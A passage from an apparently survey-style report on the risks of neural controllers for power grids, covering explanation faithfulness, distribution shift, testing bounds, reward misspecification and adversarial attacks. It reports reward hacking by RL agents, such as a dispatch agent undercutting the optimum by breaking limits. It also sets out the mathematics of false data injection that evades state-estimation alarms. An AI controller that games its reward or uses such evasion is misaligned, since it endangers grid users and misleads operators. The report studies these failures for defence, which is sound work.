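The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states, and one of the network's top three actions in 99.9%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because two of the 219 possible actions dominated the network's choices. The tree depends mainly on how equipment is connected, while the network depends mainly on how heavily lines are loaded. An auditor who used the tree to explain the network would be wrong about the action in more than a fifth of the states, and could be wrong about the reason in many of the others.

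But the tree controlled the grid better than the network did. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test runs, against 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds think this is partly because the network had not finished training and still chose some actions at random. If the tree runs the grid, its mismatch with the network no longer matters, because the auditor is reading the rule that is in use. A readable rule can still be unsafe. In one run, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

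As Logemann and Veith point out, a tree trained to copy an agent from its records covers only what the agent has done so far, and an auditor may care most about conditions the agent has not yet met. Adding leaves to the tree cannot extend it to those conditions.

### Running a readable policy instead

Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, start from the idea that a readable model should make the control decisions. They trained a neural controller for a 370 MW Belgian offshore wind farm to decide each minute whether to depart from the farm's trading schedule. The farm earns money if the departure helps to balance the grid and pays if it doesn't. They then fitted a model whose output is a sum of terms, each of which depends on one or two inputs and can be drawn as a curve or a coloured map.

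A readable model also lets experts find and correct bad rules. The first version raised the farm's output whenever it had already produced more than scheduled in the current quarter-hour. If the wind had simply been stronger than forecast, that rule would have made the farm keep overproducing regardless of what the grid needed. The researchers replaced that term, and the final model has one curve and six maps. They tested the controllers in a simulation with six months of real data:

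| Controller | Average cost, € per MW installed per quarter-hour | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | – |
| Simple price threshold, common in industry | 1.47 | 54% |
| Small decision tree | 0.75 | 77% |
| Readable model, edited by experts | 0.58 | 82% |
| Readable model, unedited | 0.36 | 89% |
| Neural controller | 0.21 | 93% |

The edited model accounts for only 57% of the variation in the neural controller's actions, so it would be a poor explanation of that controller, but it achieves most of the savings. Using a readable rule means giving up the rest, and that loss may be larger for a controller with hundreds of inputs than for this one, which has five.

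Some of the readable rules are still puzzling. The model cuts output more sharply when the price is between −€150 and −€200 than when it is slightly lower. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that other companies' software may react only at lower prices, so fewer competitors respond in this range. This is a reasonable guess, but the curve alone cannot confirm it.

### How an explanation can be plausible and wrong

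Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to a person, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg.

Inputs that move together can easily produce an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Suppose voltages A and B, measured at neighbouring buses, are almost always equal, but a network's output depends only on A. Both voltages are high, and the network tells an inverter to absorb reactive power at 20% of its rating, compared with an average of zero. One version of the Shapley calculation fills in unknown inputs with values that fit the known ones. Knowing only A moves the expected output from 0 to 20, and so does knowing only B, because a high B implies a high A. The formula therefore gives each voltage a value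 of 10. These values add up to the correct total, and an engineer would find it plausible that two high voltages led to the action. But the controller would act on a false reading if meter A failed, whereas a failure of meter B would have no effect.

A different version fills in the unknown inputs independently and correctly gives 20 to A and 0 to B. But it has to run the network on states in which neighbouring voltages disagree. These states almost never happen, and training may not have covered them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant that accounts for dependencies between inputs, but somebody has to know what they are.

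*PowerGraph* (Varbella, Amara and colleagues, 2024) compared plausible and faithful explanations on simulated grids. Its neural networks predict whether an initial outage will lead to a cascading failure that cuts off customers, but they don't control the grid. The study used various explanation methods to identify which lines mattered to each prediction. It tested plausibility by comparing the chosen lines with those that failed in the simulated cascade, and faithfulness by measuring how far the prediction changed without the chosen lines. Methods that did well on one test mostly did badly on the other. Two of the most faithful methods picked out none of the lines that failed in the cascade. Even the true list of failed lines often explained the prediction poorly. An engineer who judged the methods by whether their explanations made physical sense would have chosen ones that explained the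 cascade rather than the network's prediction.

Fluent text makes a wrong explanation harder to notice. A language model rated the explanations in *XRL-LLM* at 4.13 out of 5, using criteria such as coherence and fluency that a wrong explanation can also meet. One example in the paper relies on bus 24 being downstream of bus 17, but the two buses are on separate branches in the usual layout of that test network.

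Outside the power sector, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that Shapley-based explanations violated a faithfulness test in 6% of cases on house-price data and 26% on wine-quality data. Common faithfulness tests, which remove inputs and observe the output, have severe limitations themselves, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that a dishonest supplier could also connect the explanation software to a different model from the one in service.

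### Reconstructing an incident

*Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (2024) argues that explanations matter partly because investigators must be able to examine damage after a failure. People are too slow to approve each action in emergency control, so the investigation may be the first time anyone asks why the controller acted.

In the earlier example of the town that needs 150 MW, suppose operators lower the line's limit from 100 to 80 MW on a hot day, but the dispatch stays at 100 MW and the line fails. If a conventional program made the dispatch, investigators can check the limit in its saved inputs to tell whether the update never arrived (100 MW) or the program broke its own constraint (80 MW).

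Suppose instead that a surrogate made the dispatch and its saved inputs show the correct limit of 80 MW. Investigators can rerun the surrogate with limits of 70, 80, 90 and 100 MW. They might find that its answer hardly changes below 90 MW, which would be strong evidence about what happened, obtained without reading the weights. To learn why, they would need the training data, which might contain very few cases with a low limit. They would also need to find out where else the same fault occurs. Engineers can correct a line of code without changing the rest, but retraining the network to fix this fault may change its other answers.

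Even the rerun requires the exact version of the weights and the inputs as the network received them, after any processing. Some policies choose actions at random with learned probabilities, so a rerun may give a different action unless the software also saved the random numbers. If a supplier holds the records, the investigation depends on its cooperation, and Stewart and colleagues note that some suppliers may not exist for long. Whatever the law requires companies to document, missing records could force an operator to switch off every copy of a controller because the operator cannot tell which copies share the fault.

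### Conventional software and human judgement are opaque too

Defenders of neural controllers can fairly reply that this comparison makes the alternatives look easier to inspect than they are. Real dispatch programs handle millions of limits, and suppliers often keep the code secret. Day-ahead planning is harder to explain than the two-plant example because its yes-or-no decisions do not have simple shadow prices. Solvers also commonly stop once a plan is close enough to the best one, so one plant may run instead of another mostly because of when the calculation stopped. Human operators may sincerely explain a decision but leave out what influenced them. Grid companies manage these problems by checking results, and they could do the same with a neural controller.

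Checking a controller's output without inspecting the controller itself works well for a single proposed dispatch. An auditor can see that 103 MW exceeds a 100 MW limit without knowing whether it came from a solver, a person or a neural network. This approach also works for forecasts, which operators can compare with what happened. It is weaker for fast closed-loop control, where there may be no time to check an action before it takes effect and the harm may come from a sequence of actions that each look acceptable.

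A neural controller is hardest to inspect for conditions that nobody has tried. An auditor can read a dispatch program's constraints to learn what it should do in new conditions, and can at least ask a human operator what they would do. To find out what a neural network would do, the auditor has to run it on that case. A controller with 100 inputs, each at one of only ten levels, has 10^100 possible input combinations, so statistical testing can cover only a tiny share of them. Formal verification can sometimes prove that a network respects a limit for every input in a stated range. The proof doesn't require understanding the network's weights, but it does require access to them, which a supplier may refuse.

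## Why testing can miss failures outside the training conditions

A neural controller can fail without an attack if the grid reaches a state that neither training nor testing covered. A clean test record rules out some of this risk, but how much depends on the number of tests and how closely they resemble real operation.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a controller fails on a fraction p of its decisions. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

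(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100,000 simulated decisions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so that rate would mean about three failures a year. To lower this limit to one failure in ten years, engineers would need about 3.2 million simulated decisions without a failure, or 30 years of simulated operation.

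The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that test conditions are like those in use. Decisions five minutes apart are far from independent, because the grid hardly changes between them. The 100,000 decisions cover about 50 simulated weeks. If the controller tends to handle a whole week well or badly, the effective sample size is closer to 50, and the bound is 3/50, or 6% of weeks. That is again about three a year, but it now counts bad weeks, each of which could include many wrong actions. Emergencies can cluster errors in this way, because a storm can hold the grid in an unfamiliar state for hours, and a controller that gets the first decision wrong will probably get the next ones wrong too.

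Emergencies are also rare in test data. Suppose they account for 0.1% of decisions, or about 105 a year. A test with the same proportions includes only 100 emergency decisions, so it bounds the failure rate in emergencies at 3% per decision. If the simulator never produces a particular kind of emergency, the test gives no bound for it. Operating records may not help much either. According to Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, control-room staff can go a whole career without performing some high-impact tasks.

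### How a grid departs from its training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it operates in. A change in the grid's physical network is an especially difficult kind. Suppose two identical lines share a flow of 600 MW, and a surrogate model has learned that each carries half. If one line goes out of service, the other carries all 600 MW. The correct answer for that line has doubled, although demand and generation have not changed. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) calls this an operator shift, because the relation between inputs and outputs has changed, not just the inputs.

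In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three foundation models, which are large networks trained on many grids so that they can be adapted to others. They compared the models with the DC approximation, the simplified linear form of the flow equations. One model, GENCO, had received extra training on the 118-bus test grid. Its error on that grid rose up to 5.5-fold when the researchers removed lines and up to 20-fold when they added one, though it was still more accurate than the DC approximation each time.

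Jolotia and Pareek explain the difference using the DC equations. The voltage angles θ that determine line flows satisfy Bθ = p, where p lists the net power entering the grid at each bus. Each line contributes a term b·a·aᵀ to the matrix B, where b measures how easily power flows along the line and a marks its two ends. An outage removes a term, so a training set of intact grids and outages contains only matrices made from the original terms, and averaging them introduces no others. A new line adds a term found in none of these matrices, so the model has to extrapolate. Jolotia and Pareek caution that this argument is only indicative for the full alternating-current equations.

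Load can also leave the training range, for instance in a heatwave or a cold spell. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained dispatch surrogates on typical conditions for a 118-bus grid, then tested them on harder ones without retraining. When loads varied about twice as widely as in training, the typical error measure doubled or tripled. In a heavily loaded, congested case, the error of the best-ranked network for the full equations rose from 0.306% to 87.063%. Part of that increase comes from the test design, because the congested case also changed the grid's operating limits and the network receives only the loads as input. But limits change on real grids too. Surrogates trained with penalties for breaking the limits failed about as badly, because the penalties were based on the old limits.

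Extrapolating to heavy load is hard because, as a grid approaches the most power it can deliver, each extra megawatt lowers the voltage by more than the last. Jolotia and Pareek found that GENCO's predicted voltage kept falling at a gentler slope than the true voltage, and that its error at the limit was 100 to 1,000 times larger than in normal conditions. Another model, GridSFM, performed well up to the limit. At 10% beyond it, where no valid dispatch exists, GridSFM still returned answers, whereas a conventional solver would have failed to converge and reported the failure.

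*Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026) names renewable generation, extreme weather and data centres as growing sources of uncertainty. New equipment can change the effect of a controller's actions. For example, a new solar inverter with its own voltage control may respond to the same low voltage as the neural controller, and the two corrections together may overshoot. Chen and colleagues point out that many reinforcement learning methods assume that the effects of an action in a given state stay the same over time. On a grid these effects change, and the power literature has not explored the problem adequately.

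Missing telemetry can also mislead a neural network, which needs a value for every input. When a meter stops reporting, the software has to fill the gap. A zero looks like a collapsed voltage, while repeating the last good reading hides any later drop. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Voltage Controls for Power Systems under Disturbances*, Wang (2024) divided voltage control among several agents that can each act alone, and reports that they kept supporting the voltage in simulation when communication between them failed.

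### What simulators leave out

A controller trained in a simulator can also fail because the simulator was wrong. Grid2Op, the software behind the RTE competitions, models nonlinear power flows, line limits and how quickly generators can change output. But its demand and generation data represent "ideal conditions", according to *RL2Grid*. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes how Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps and disconnects a line that stays above its limit for three steps in a row. Real protection relays can act in a fraction of a second, and an agent trained on five-minute steps gets no experience of what happens between them, including oscillations like those in the Iberian blackout.

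Researchers sometimes loosen the rules further. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) sets the limits on how many substations and lines an agent may change at once to 9999, effectively removing them. This is reasonable for studying an algorithm, but the resulting policy may depend on switching combinations that no control room would permit.

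Replacing the simulator with a faster neural surrogate adds further errors. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained an agent to disconnect customers when voltage fails to recover after a fault. The reward changed abruptly near the minimum acceptable voltage. This had no effect on training with the full simulator but badly disrupted training with the surrogate, presumably because a small error in the predicted voltage could put a case on the wrong side of the jump. The researchers replaced the jump with a gradual penalty.

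In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), a study from outside the power sector, a simulator-trained agent scored about 11.6 in simulation, on a scale normalised to human performance, but less than 0.03 on physical hardware. The ratio is unlikely to be the same on a grid, where engineers have spent decades refining their models, but a high simulation score alone guarantees little about performance on real equipment.

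### The ISO New England study

Operators at ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States, worked with university researchers to test how much these problems matter for voltage control. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used two standard test cases, the IEEE 14-bus system and the synthetic Illinois 200-bus system, along with ISO New England's own node-breaker model, which represents individual circuit breakers. The ISO New England model has about 21,000 buses, but the researchers merged those connected only by breakers and analysed about 1,200.

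As with Grid Mind, the agents had to bring every voltage into range in as few actions as possible. The study varied what they met in testing:

| Test | Grid model | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong line data during training, correct data in testing | 14-bus and 200-bus | 5,000 | Near-optimal voltage control, some increase in power losses |
| Any of the ten most heavily loaded lines out | 200-bus | 10,000 | Voltages corrected |
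| Twenty selected outages of one or two components | New England | Not stated | Voltages corrected |
| Ten outages that were not in training | New England | 5,000 | Every violation corrected in one action |

In the line-data test, Shi and colleagues trained agents with an 8% or 20% error in one line's impedance (its opposition to current), or with random errors of up to 20% on every line. Performance barely fell. The main drop came when they added power losses to the reward, because agents with wrong line data reduced losses less. They conclude that inaccurate models may affect efficiency without seriously compromising voltage control. A likely reason is that the acceptable voltage range is wide enough to tolerate a small error, while losses are lowest at a single setting and any departure from it increases them.

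In the same study, an agent whose learning method restricted it to 625 combinations of voltage settings learned more slowly and adapted less well to outages than one whose method let it choose any value in a range. The paper attributes this to the finer control that a continuous range allows, although the continuous method needs more computation and is more sensitive to tuning.

These results are better than the surrogate studies would suggest, partly because the tasks differ. A voltage agent can succeed with many different settings and can try again if its first action falls short, whereas a dispatch surrogate has to find one optimum, often at a limit, in a single pass.

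The evidence is still narrower than the study's title implies. The "real-world" testing was a simulation with correct line data, and the line-data test did not use the New England model. In some of the outage cases, losing the line fixed the voltage problem before the agent acted. The 5,000 cases with new outages covered only ten different outages. If those ten had been a random sample, a perfect record would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 26% of outages. The researchers instead chose them for variety and difficulty, so the record is more impressive than that figure suggests, but it cannot be used to calculate a valid failure rate. They left extreme grid conditions, such as very high shares of renewable power, to future work.

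### Rewards that leave something out

A controller can also fail in familiar conditions if its reward differs from what the engineers wanted. This mismatch is called reward misspecification, and a policy that exploits it is reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rule is flawed from cases where the rule is sound but the training environment has a bug or a missing constraint.

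Clearly documented cases of reward hacking on a working power grid are hard to find. Companies have little reason to publicise them, so the published record cannot show how often they happen. Simulations provide mild examples. Shi and colleagues trained an agent to correct voltages on the 200-bus grid by adjusting 17 transformers with movable taps. When the reward had no term for equipment use, the agent moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. The voltages were fine, but the extra movement added wear to the taps. Adding a bonus for each transformer left alone reduced the number of moves, and a larger bonus reduced it more.

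A result in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues looks like a more serious version of the same problem. Their reinforcement learning agent for dispatch received a reward that combined generation cost with penalties for breaking limits. On a 30-bus grid, under the simplified equations, its dispatch cost 24.5% less than the true optimum. No dispatch within the limits can cost less than the optimum, so the saving came from breaking them. The penalties may have been too small to outweigh the lower cost, although poor training could also explain the result.

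More capable agents can make the problem worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed reward functions. None involved grid control. The stronger agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on and less of the reward the designers intended. In some cases behaviour changed abruptly as the model grew, so testing a smaller model would not have revealed the change.

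Test scores, like rewards, can miss failures in quantities they don't measure. When Jolotia and Pareek added a short, heavily loaded line to a 2,000-bus grid, GridSFM's error in generation cost stayed at 1.1%, so checking only the cost would not have revealed a problem. But the average breach of reactive-power limits at the three nearest generator buses rose from 23% to 482% of the generators' permitted range.

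### Broader training and harder tests

One remedy is to train on more varied conditions. Sanghi and colleagues tested this by training power-flow surrogates on grids of up to 118 buses and evaluating them on a 500-bus grid. Multiplying the electrical properties of each line by a random factor during training reduced one surrogate's error on the larger grid by up to 54.6%. Randomly removing lines and generators gave inconsistent results, perhaps because some of the resulting grids could not physically operate. Training on three small grids together worked about as well as training on the best single one, and surrogates trained on the 500-bus grid itself still performed better.

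Training on more data from a single grid also has limits. GENCO's error on the original 118-bus grid kept falling as its developers increased the extra training from 1,000 to 250,000 solved cases. On versions of that grid with an added line, Jolotia and Pareek found that the error stopped falling at around 10,000 cases, and the final error was still more than ten times the error on the original grid.

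A better description of the grid can help a network handle outages it was not trained on. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) trained networks to copy an expert program that switches equipment between busbars. On outages outside the training set, a plain network's agreement with the expert fell from 76.6% to 34.7%. A graph neural network, whose structure follows the connections of the grid, fell only from 78.5% to 65.1%. Operation suffered less than these figures suggest, since several actions can be good enough. The plain network completed 83.7% of days with unfamiliar outages, compared with 86.3% with familiar ones. However, the unfamiliar outages were somewhat easier, since doing nothing also completed more days with them than with the familiar ones.

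In the same study, simulating each action before taking it raised the plain network's score on unfamiliar outages from 83.7% to 87.9%. Handing over to a slower expert program whenever a line exceeded its limit raised it to 94.5%. Liu and colleagues found that only methods that corrected or re-solved the dispatch using the new limits kept violations low in the congested case. The most thorough of these methods took about 560 milliseconds per dispatch on the 118-bus grid, roughly 50 times as long as the plain network. On a 300-bus grid, it failed to find a solution in 10.8% of ordinary cases.

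*Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) reports that adding features that describe the network's shape gave a modest improvement, which held on outages outside the training set. Work on traffic signals suggests that larger gains might come from estimating how reality differs from the simulation. According to *Sim2Signal* (2026), methods that do this generally recover performance more consistently than methods that train on random variations. For a grid, that would mean using measurements to correct the line data before retraining.

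Stress testing samples rare conditions more heavily than they occur in normal operation. In the earlier example, only 100 of the 100,000 ordinary decisions were made in emergencies. If engineers instead simulate 10,000 emergency decisions and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate falls from 3% to 0.03% per emergency decision, or from about three failures a year to one in about 30 years. The calculation still assumes that the cases are independent, and it covers only the emergencies that the engineers thought to simulate.

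### Shadow running and unfamiliar inputs

In shadow running, a controller receives live data and proposes actions, but its output is not connected to any equipment. Engineers compare the proposals with what operators did. Shadow running exposes the controller to real meter faults, delays and demand, which simulators reproduce poorly.

A year of shadow running yields only 105,120 decisions, nearly all of them in ordinary conditions, and the few emergency decisions may come from two or three storms. The grid also responds only to the operator's actions. If the controller would have lowered a generator's voltage at 14:00 but the operator did not, shadow running doesn't show what state the grid would have been in at 14:05 or what the controller would have done next. Engineers can simulate both, but the results are again subject to the simulator's errors.

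Another safeguard is to detect inputs unlike the training data and hand control to an operator or a simpler fallback controller that engineers understand well. The most basic detector checks whether each reading is within its training range. A better one also checks combinations of readings. For example, two neighbouring buses might have voltages of 1.04 and 0.96 times normal, each within its training range, even though the two values never occurred together in training.

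Jolotia and Pareek's results show how such detectors can miss a failure. They compared unfamiliar grids with the training grids on five properties, including size and how densely the lines interconnect. One grid was within the training range on all five, yet the error of the third model, LUMINA, was 17 times that of the DC approximation. In another test, they made 12 lines six times longer, and LUMINA went from five times more accurate than the DC approximation to 1.8 times less accurate. A detector that examines only LUMINA's inputs could not have detected the longer lines, because those inputs do not include the electrical properties of lines.

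Checking the output against the physics can catch some of these cases. Power entering each bus must equal power leaving it, and software can calculate the mismatch without knowing the right answer. GENCO's mismatch grew enormously near the loading limit, which would have been an obvious warning, but LUMINA's stayed at 136 MW however long the lines became.

Setting a detector's sensitivity also involves a trade-off. If it flags 1% of ordinary decisions, operators get about three false alarms a day and may start to ignore them. A less sensitive detector will tend to hand over control only when the grid is already in trouble. Cassiadoro and colleagues list manual takeover as one condition for control-room staff to accept a new tool, but staff who take over in an emergency may be doing the task for the first time.

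## Misleading a controller through its measurements

A controller that works well on accurate data can still do harm if somebody falsifies its measurements. The attacker does not have to take over the controller or the equipment, because the controller issues the harmful command in the normal way. Researchers can easily demonstrate this in a simulator, but an attacker on a real grid would need a lot of access and knowledge.

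### What the attacker needs

The attacker first needs access to the data. Readings travel from a meter over a communication network to the control centre's software, and the attacker could change them at any point along the way. A change made before state estimation has to pass the estimator's consistency check, while a later change avoids the check but requires access to the control centre's own computers. A controller that reads local meters directly may have no such check.

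The attacker also has to know the grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) introduced the best-known attack on measurements in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, and acknowledged that it makes strong demands on the attacker. Their longer journal version (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) explains that the attacker must know which lines and equipment are currently connected. This changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre knows it. Many of the meters are also in physically protected substations.

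To exploit a particular neural controller, the attacker must also know how it responds. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the controller's weights. Most black-box tests withhold the weights but still allow queries, in which the attacker feeds the controller trial inputs and sees what it does. On a real grid, that would require a copy of the controller or a way to send trial inputs to the live one unnoticed. *HKD-ACPA* (2026), on attacks against neural networks that detect false data, likewise objects that most existing methods assume either full access to the model or repeated queries. The attacker it considers has only local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs.

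These requirements apply to a controller already in service. Somebody who tampers with the model before installation faces different obstacles.

### How false data can pass the consistency check

In false data injection, the attacker falsifies measurements so that the grid's own consistency checks do not notice. Liu, Ning and Reiter worked with the linear DC approximation of the flow equations, in which readings and grid state are related by:

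z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the state of the grid (in this approximation, usually the voltage angles), and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H converts a state into the readings that perfect meters would give. H depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.

The estimator calculates x̂, the state that best fits the readings, z. It then subtracts Hx̂, the readings that this state implies, from z to get the residual. The software raises an alarm if the residual's overall size, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, which engineers set so that ordinary meter errors rarely trigger an alarm.

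Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same power flow, which is really 100 MW. The estimate is the average of the two readings, and the alarm threshold is 2 MW.

| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Estimate | Size of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 101 | 99 | 100 | 1.4 | No |
| 20 MW added to one meter | 121 | 99 | 110 | 15.6 | Yes |
| 20 MW added to both meters | 121 | 119 | 120 | 1.4 | No |

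Adding 20 MW to both readings raises the estimate by 20 MW but leaves the residual unchanged, because the difference between the readings stays the same.

The same thing can happen with any number of meters. Let a be the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the best-fitting state moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

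In the two-meter case, H is a column of two ones and c is 20, so Hc adds 20 to each reading. On a larger grid, Hc contains the changes the meters would show if the state had moved by c. The false readings therefore describe a possible but incorrect state of the grid, and the check cannot detect them however large c is.

The attacker does not need to control every meter, since many entries of Hc can be zero. In simulations on a 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter usually needed only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one part of the state. But an attacker who is limited to a few particular meters may be unable to make any false data consistent with the other meters' readings. Protecting well-chosen meters can therefore help even if others remain unprotected.

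The 2011 version adds some limits. The linear equations become inaccurate on large grids, so false data based on them may have less effect there. The harm also depends on how the control centre uses the estimate. Liu, Ning and Reiter note that people usually take part in control-room decisions, and that experienced operators may notice something odd. A neural controller in a closed loop would act before any operator could notice.

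### Perturbations aimed at a policy

False data injection can mislead any controller, including one that engineers wrote by hand. A neural controller may also overreact to very small changes. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make its output wrong or harmful. If s is the true state and π is the policy, one version of the attacker's problem is to choose a change δ that will

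maximise d(π(s + δ), π(s)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between two actions and ε is the largest change allowed. Other versions look for the change that most reduces the reward or that pushes a chosen line towards its limit.

Random noise of the same size usually does much less damage. Suppose that, near the current state, a controller's output is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, with each weight either 0.1 or −0.1, and that every reading is wrong by 0.05. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.05. An attacker who matches the sign of each error to the sign of its weight makes them all add up, and the output moves by 0.5. The ratio between these two movements grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so with 10,000 inputs the chosen errors would move the output 100 times as far as random ones. An engineer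 who tests a controller only with random meter noise could easily miss this sensitivity.

To choose the signs, the attacker has to know whether raising each input raises or lowers the output. The attacker can calculate this from the weights or, without them, estimate it by raising and lowering each input slightly and comparing the controller's responses.

### Early tests on grid controllers

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) tested neural controllers in this way. They used two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and A2C, to train voltage controllers for a 6-bus toy grid and the IEEE 39-bus test grid. The controllers set the power of generators and storage, with penalties for energy losses, overloaded lines and bad voltages. For comparison, they also ran a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation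 problem at each step using simplified grid equations.

The attacker could query the controllers and change the normalised measurements by up to 0.05, but could not see the controllers' weights. In an action distortion attack, the attacker tried to move the controller's action as far as possible from the normal one. The table gives average rewards over 200 test cases. Lower rewards are worse.

| Grid | Controller | Honest data | Random errors | Action distortion |
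|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bus | Model predictive | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6-bus | Neural, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6-bus | Neural, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39-bus | Model predictive | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39-bus | Neural, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39-bus | Neural, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

Action distortion hurt every neural controller far more than it hurt the model predictive controller. But the individual figures are rough. On the 39-bus grid, the PPO controller scored better with random errors than with unaltered data, and its score under attack had a standard deviation of 12.5.

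In a separate state manipulation attack, the attacker tried to push one line towards its limit. On average, the model predictive controller kept that line about two to three times as far from the limit as the neural controllers did. In one 6-bus example, the false data led the PPO controller to charge a battery during peak demand, and the line was overloaded for more than eight hours of the day.

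Chen, Arnold and colleagues also attacked an agent on the network-switching task from RTE's competitions. Its average reward fell from 202 to 169 with random errors and to 42 under action distortion. But the agent was weak even with unaltered data, keeping the grid running for only 18 steps on average, or about 90 minutes. Under attack, it lasted five steps.

The study assumes that changes this small would pass the bad-data check, but it does not run the check. In the two-meter example, if both meters are accurate to within 1%, a 5% change to one of them would stand out, while a 20% change to both would not. False data passes the check when it agrees with the other readings, and even a small change can disagree with them.

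Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, attacked much stronger agents, including the winners of two of RTE's competitions. Their adversary disconnected power lines rather than falsifying measurements, so the agents received accurate data about a grid under attack. The researchers trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the agent's reward as the adversary's reward. It could attack at most once every 50 steps and could target only about a sixth of the lines. The researchers also excluded from its targets any line whose loss would cause an immediate blackout, since no agent could have prevented that.

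One winner, the PARL-agent, completed all 864 steps (three days) when nobody attacked. It lasted 104 steps on average when the adversary disconnected lines at random, and seven against the learned adversary.

The attacks also transferred between agents. The researchers trained an adversary against their own copy of another winner, the KAIST-agent, and then used it on other agents. A third-place competition agent lasted 98 steps instead of 451, and a basic agent lasted 27 instead of 128. An adversary trained against the basic agent was less effective, reducing the KAIST-agent's survival from 790 steps to 444.

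Pan and colleagues infer that the adversary had learned which lines are critical, and that keeping an agent's code secret is therefore not a sufficient defence. This makes sense for line disconnections, because the critical lines depend on the grid and are the same for every agent. The inference is weaker for falsified measurements, which may exploit quirks of one particular neural network.

### Training against an attacker

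Adversarial training exposes a controller to attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Pan and colleagues gave the KAIST-agent 100 rounds of ordinary training and then 100 rounds with an adversary disconnecting lines. The table shows how many of the 864 steps the agent lasted on average after this training.

| Adversary used in training | No attack | Random disconnections | Learned adversary |
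|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary helped the agent in every test, including the one with no attack, but the improved agent still lasted only about 28 hours against that adversary. An agent trained against random disconnections withstood the learned adversary less well than one with no adversarial training. The adversary stayed fixed while the agent trained, so a new adversary trained against the improved agent might do better than the old one. Pan and colleagues left alternating rounds of attack and defence to future work.

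The average score does not always show the drawbacks of training against an opponent. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, agents trained this way earned less reward during training, as expected on a harder task, but their results varied less from run to run.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) applied adversarial training to falsified measurements. The neural controller ran a simulated 123-bus local network with 20 solar installations, along with batteries, capacitors and adjustable transformers. The attacker knew the controller's weights and could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the normal voltage.

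The researchers compared two attacks. One calculates which way to shift each reading and makes a single jump, while the other takes up to 20 smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. Over 1,200 hourly decisions, the controller allowed 650 voltage violations with unaltered data, 3,000 under the single-jump attack and 5,437 under the stepwise attack. The stepwise attack also made smaller changes, pushing 44% of the false readings to the permitted limit, compared with 92% for the single jump.

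A controller trained against the stepwise attack had no violations under either attack. A controller trained against the single jump had no violations under the single jump but 257 under the stepwise attack. As with Pan and colleagues' agents, the protection depended on the strength of the attacks used in training.

These results probably overstate the weakness of neural control in particular. Voltage is acceptable within 5% of normal, so a 10% error can make an acceptable voltage look dangerously low. A hand-written rule would also react wrongly to that error, but Chung and Zhang did not test one. They also did not check the false voltages for consistency. The attacker could not change other inputs, such as battery charge and earlier equipment settings, and the trained controller may have learned to rely on those instead.

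### False data that obey the physics

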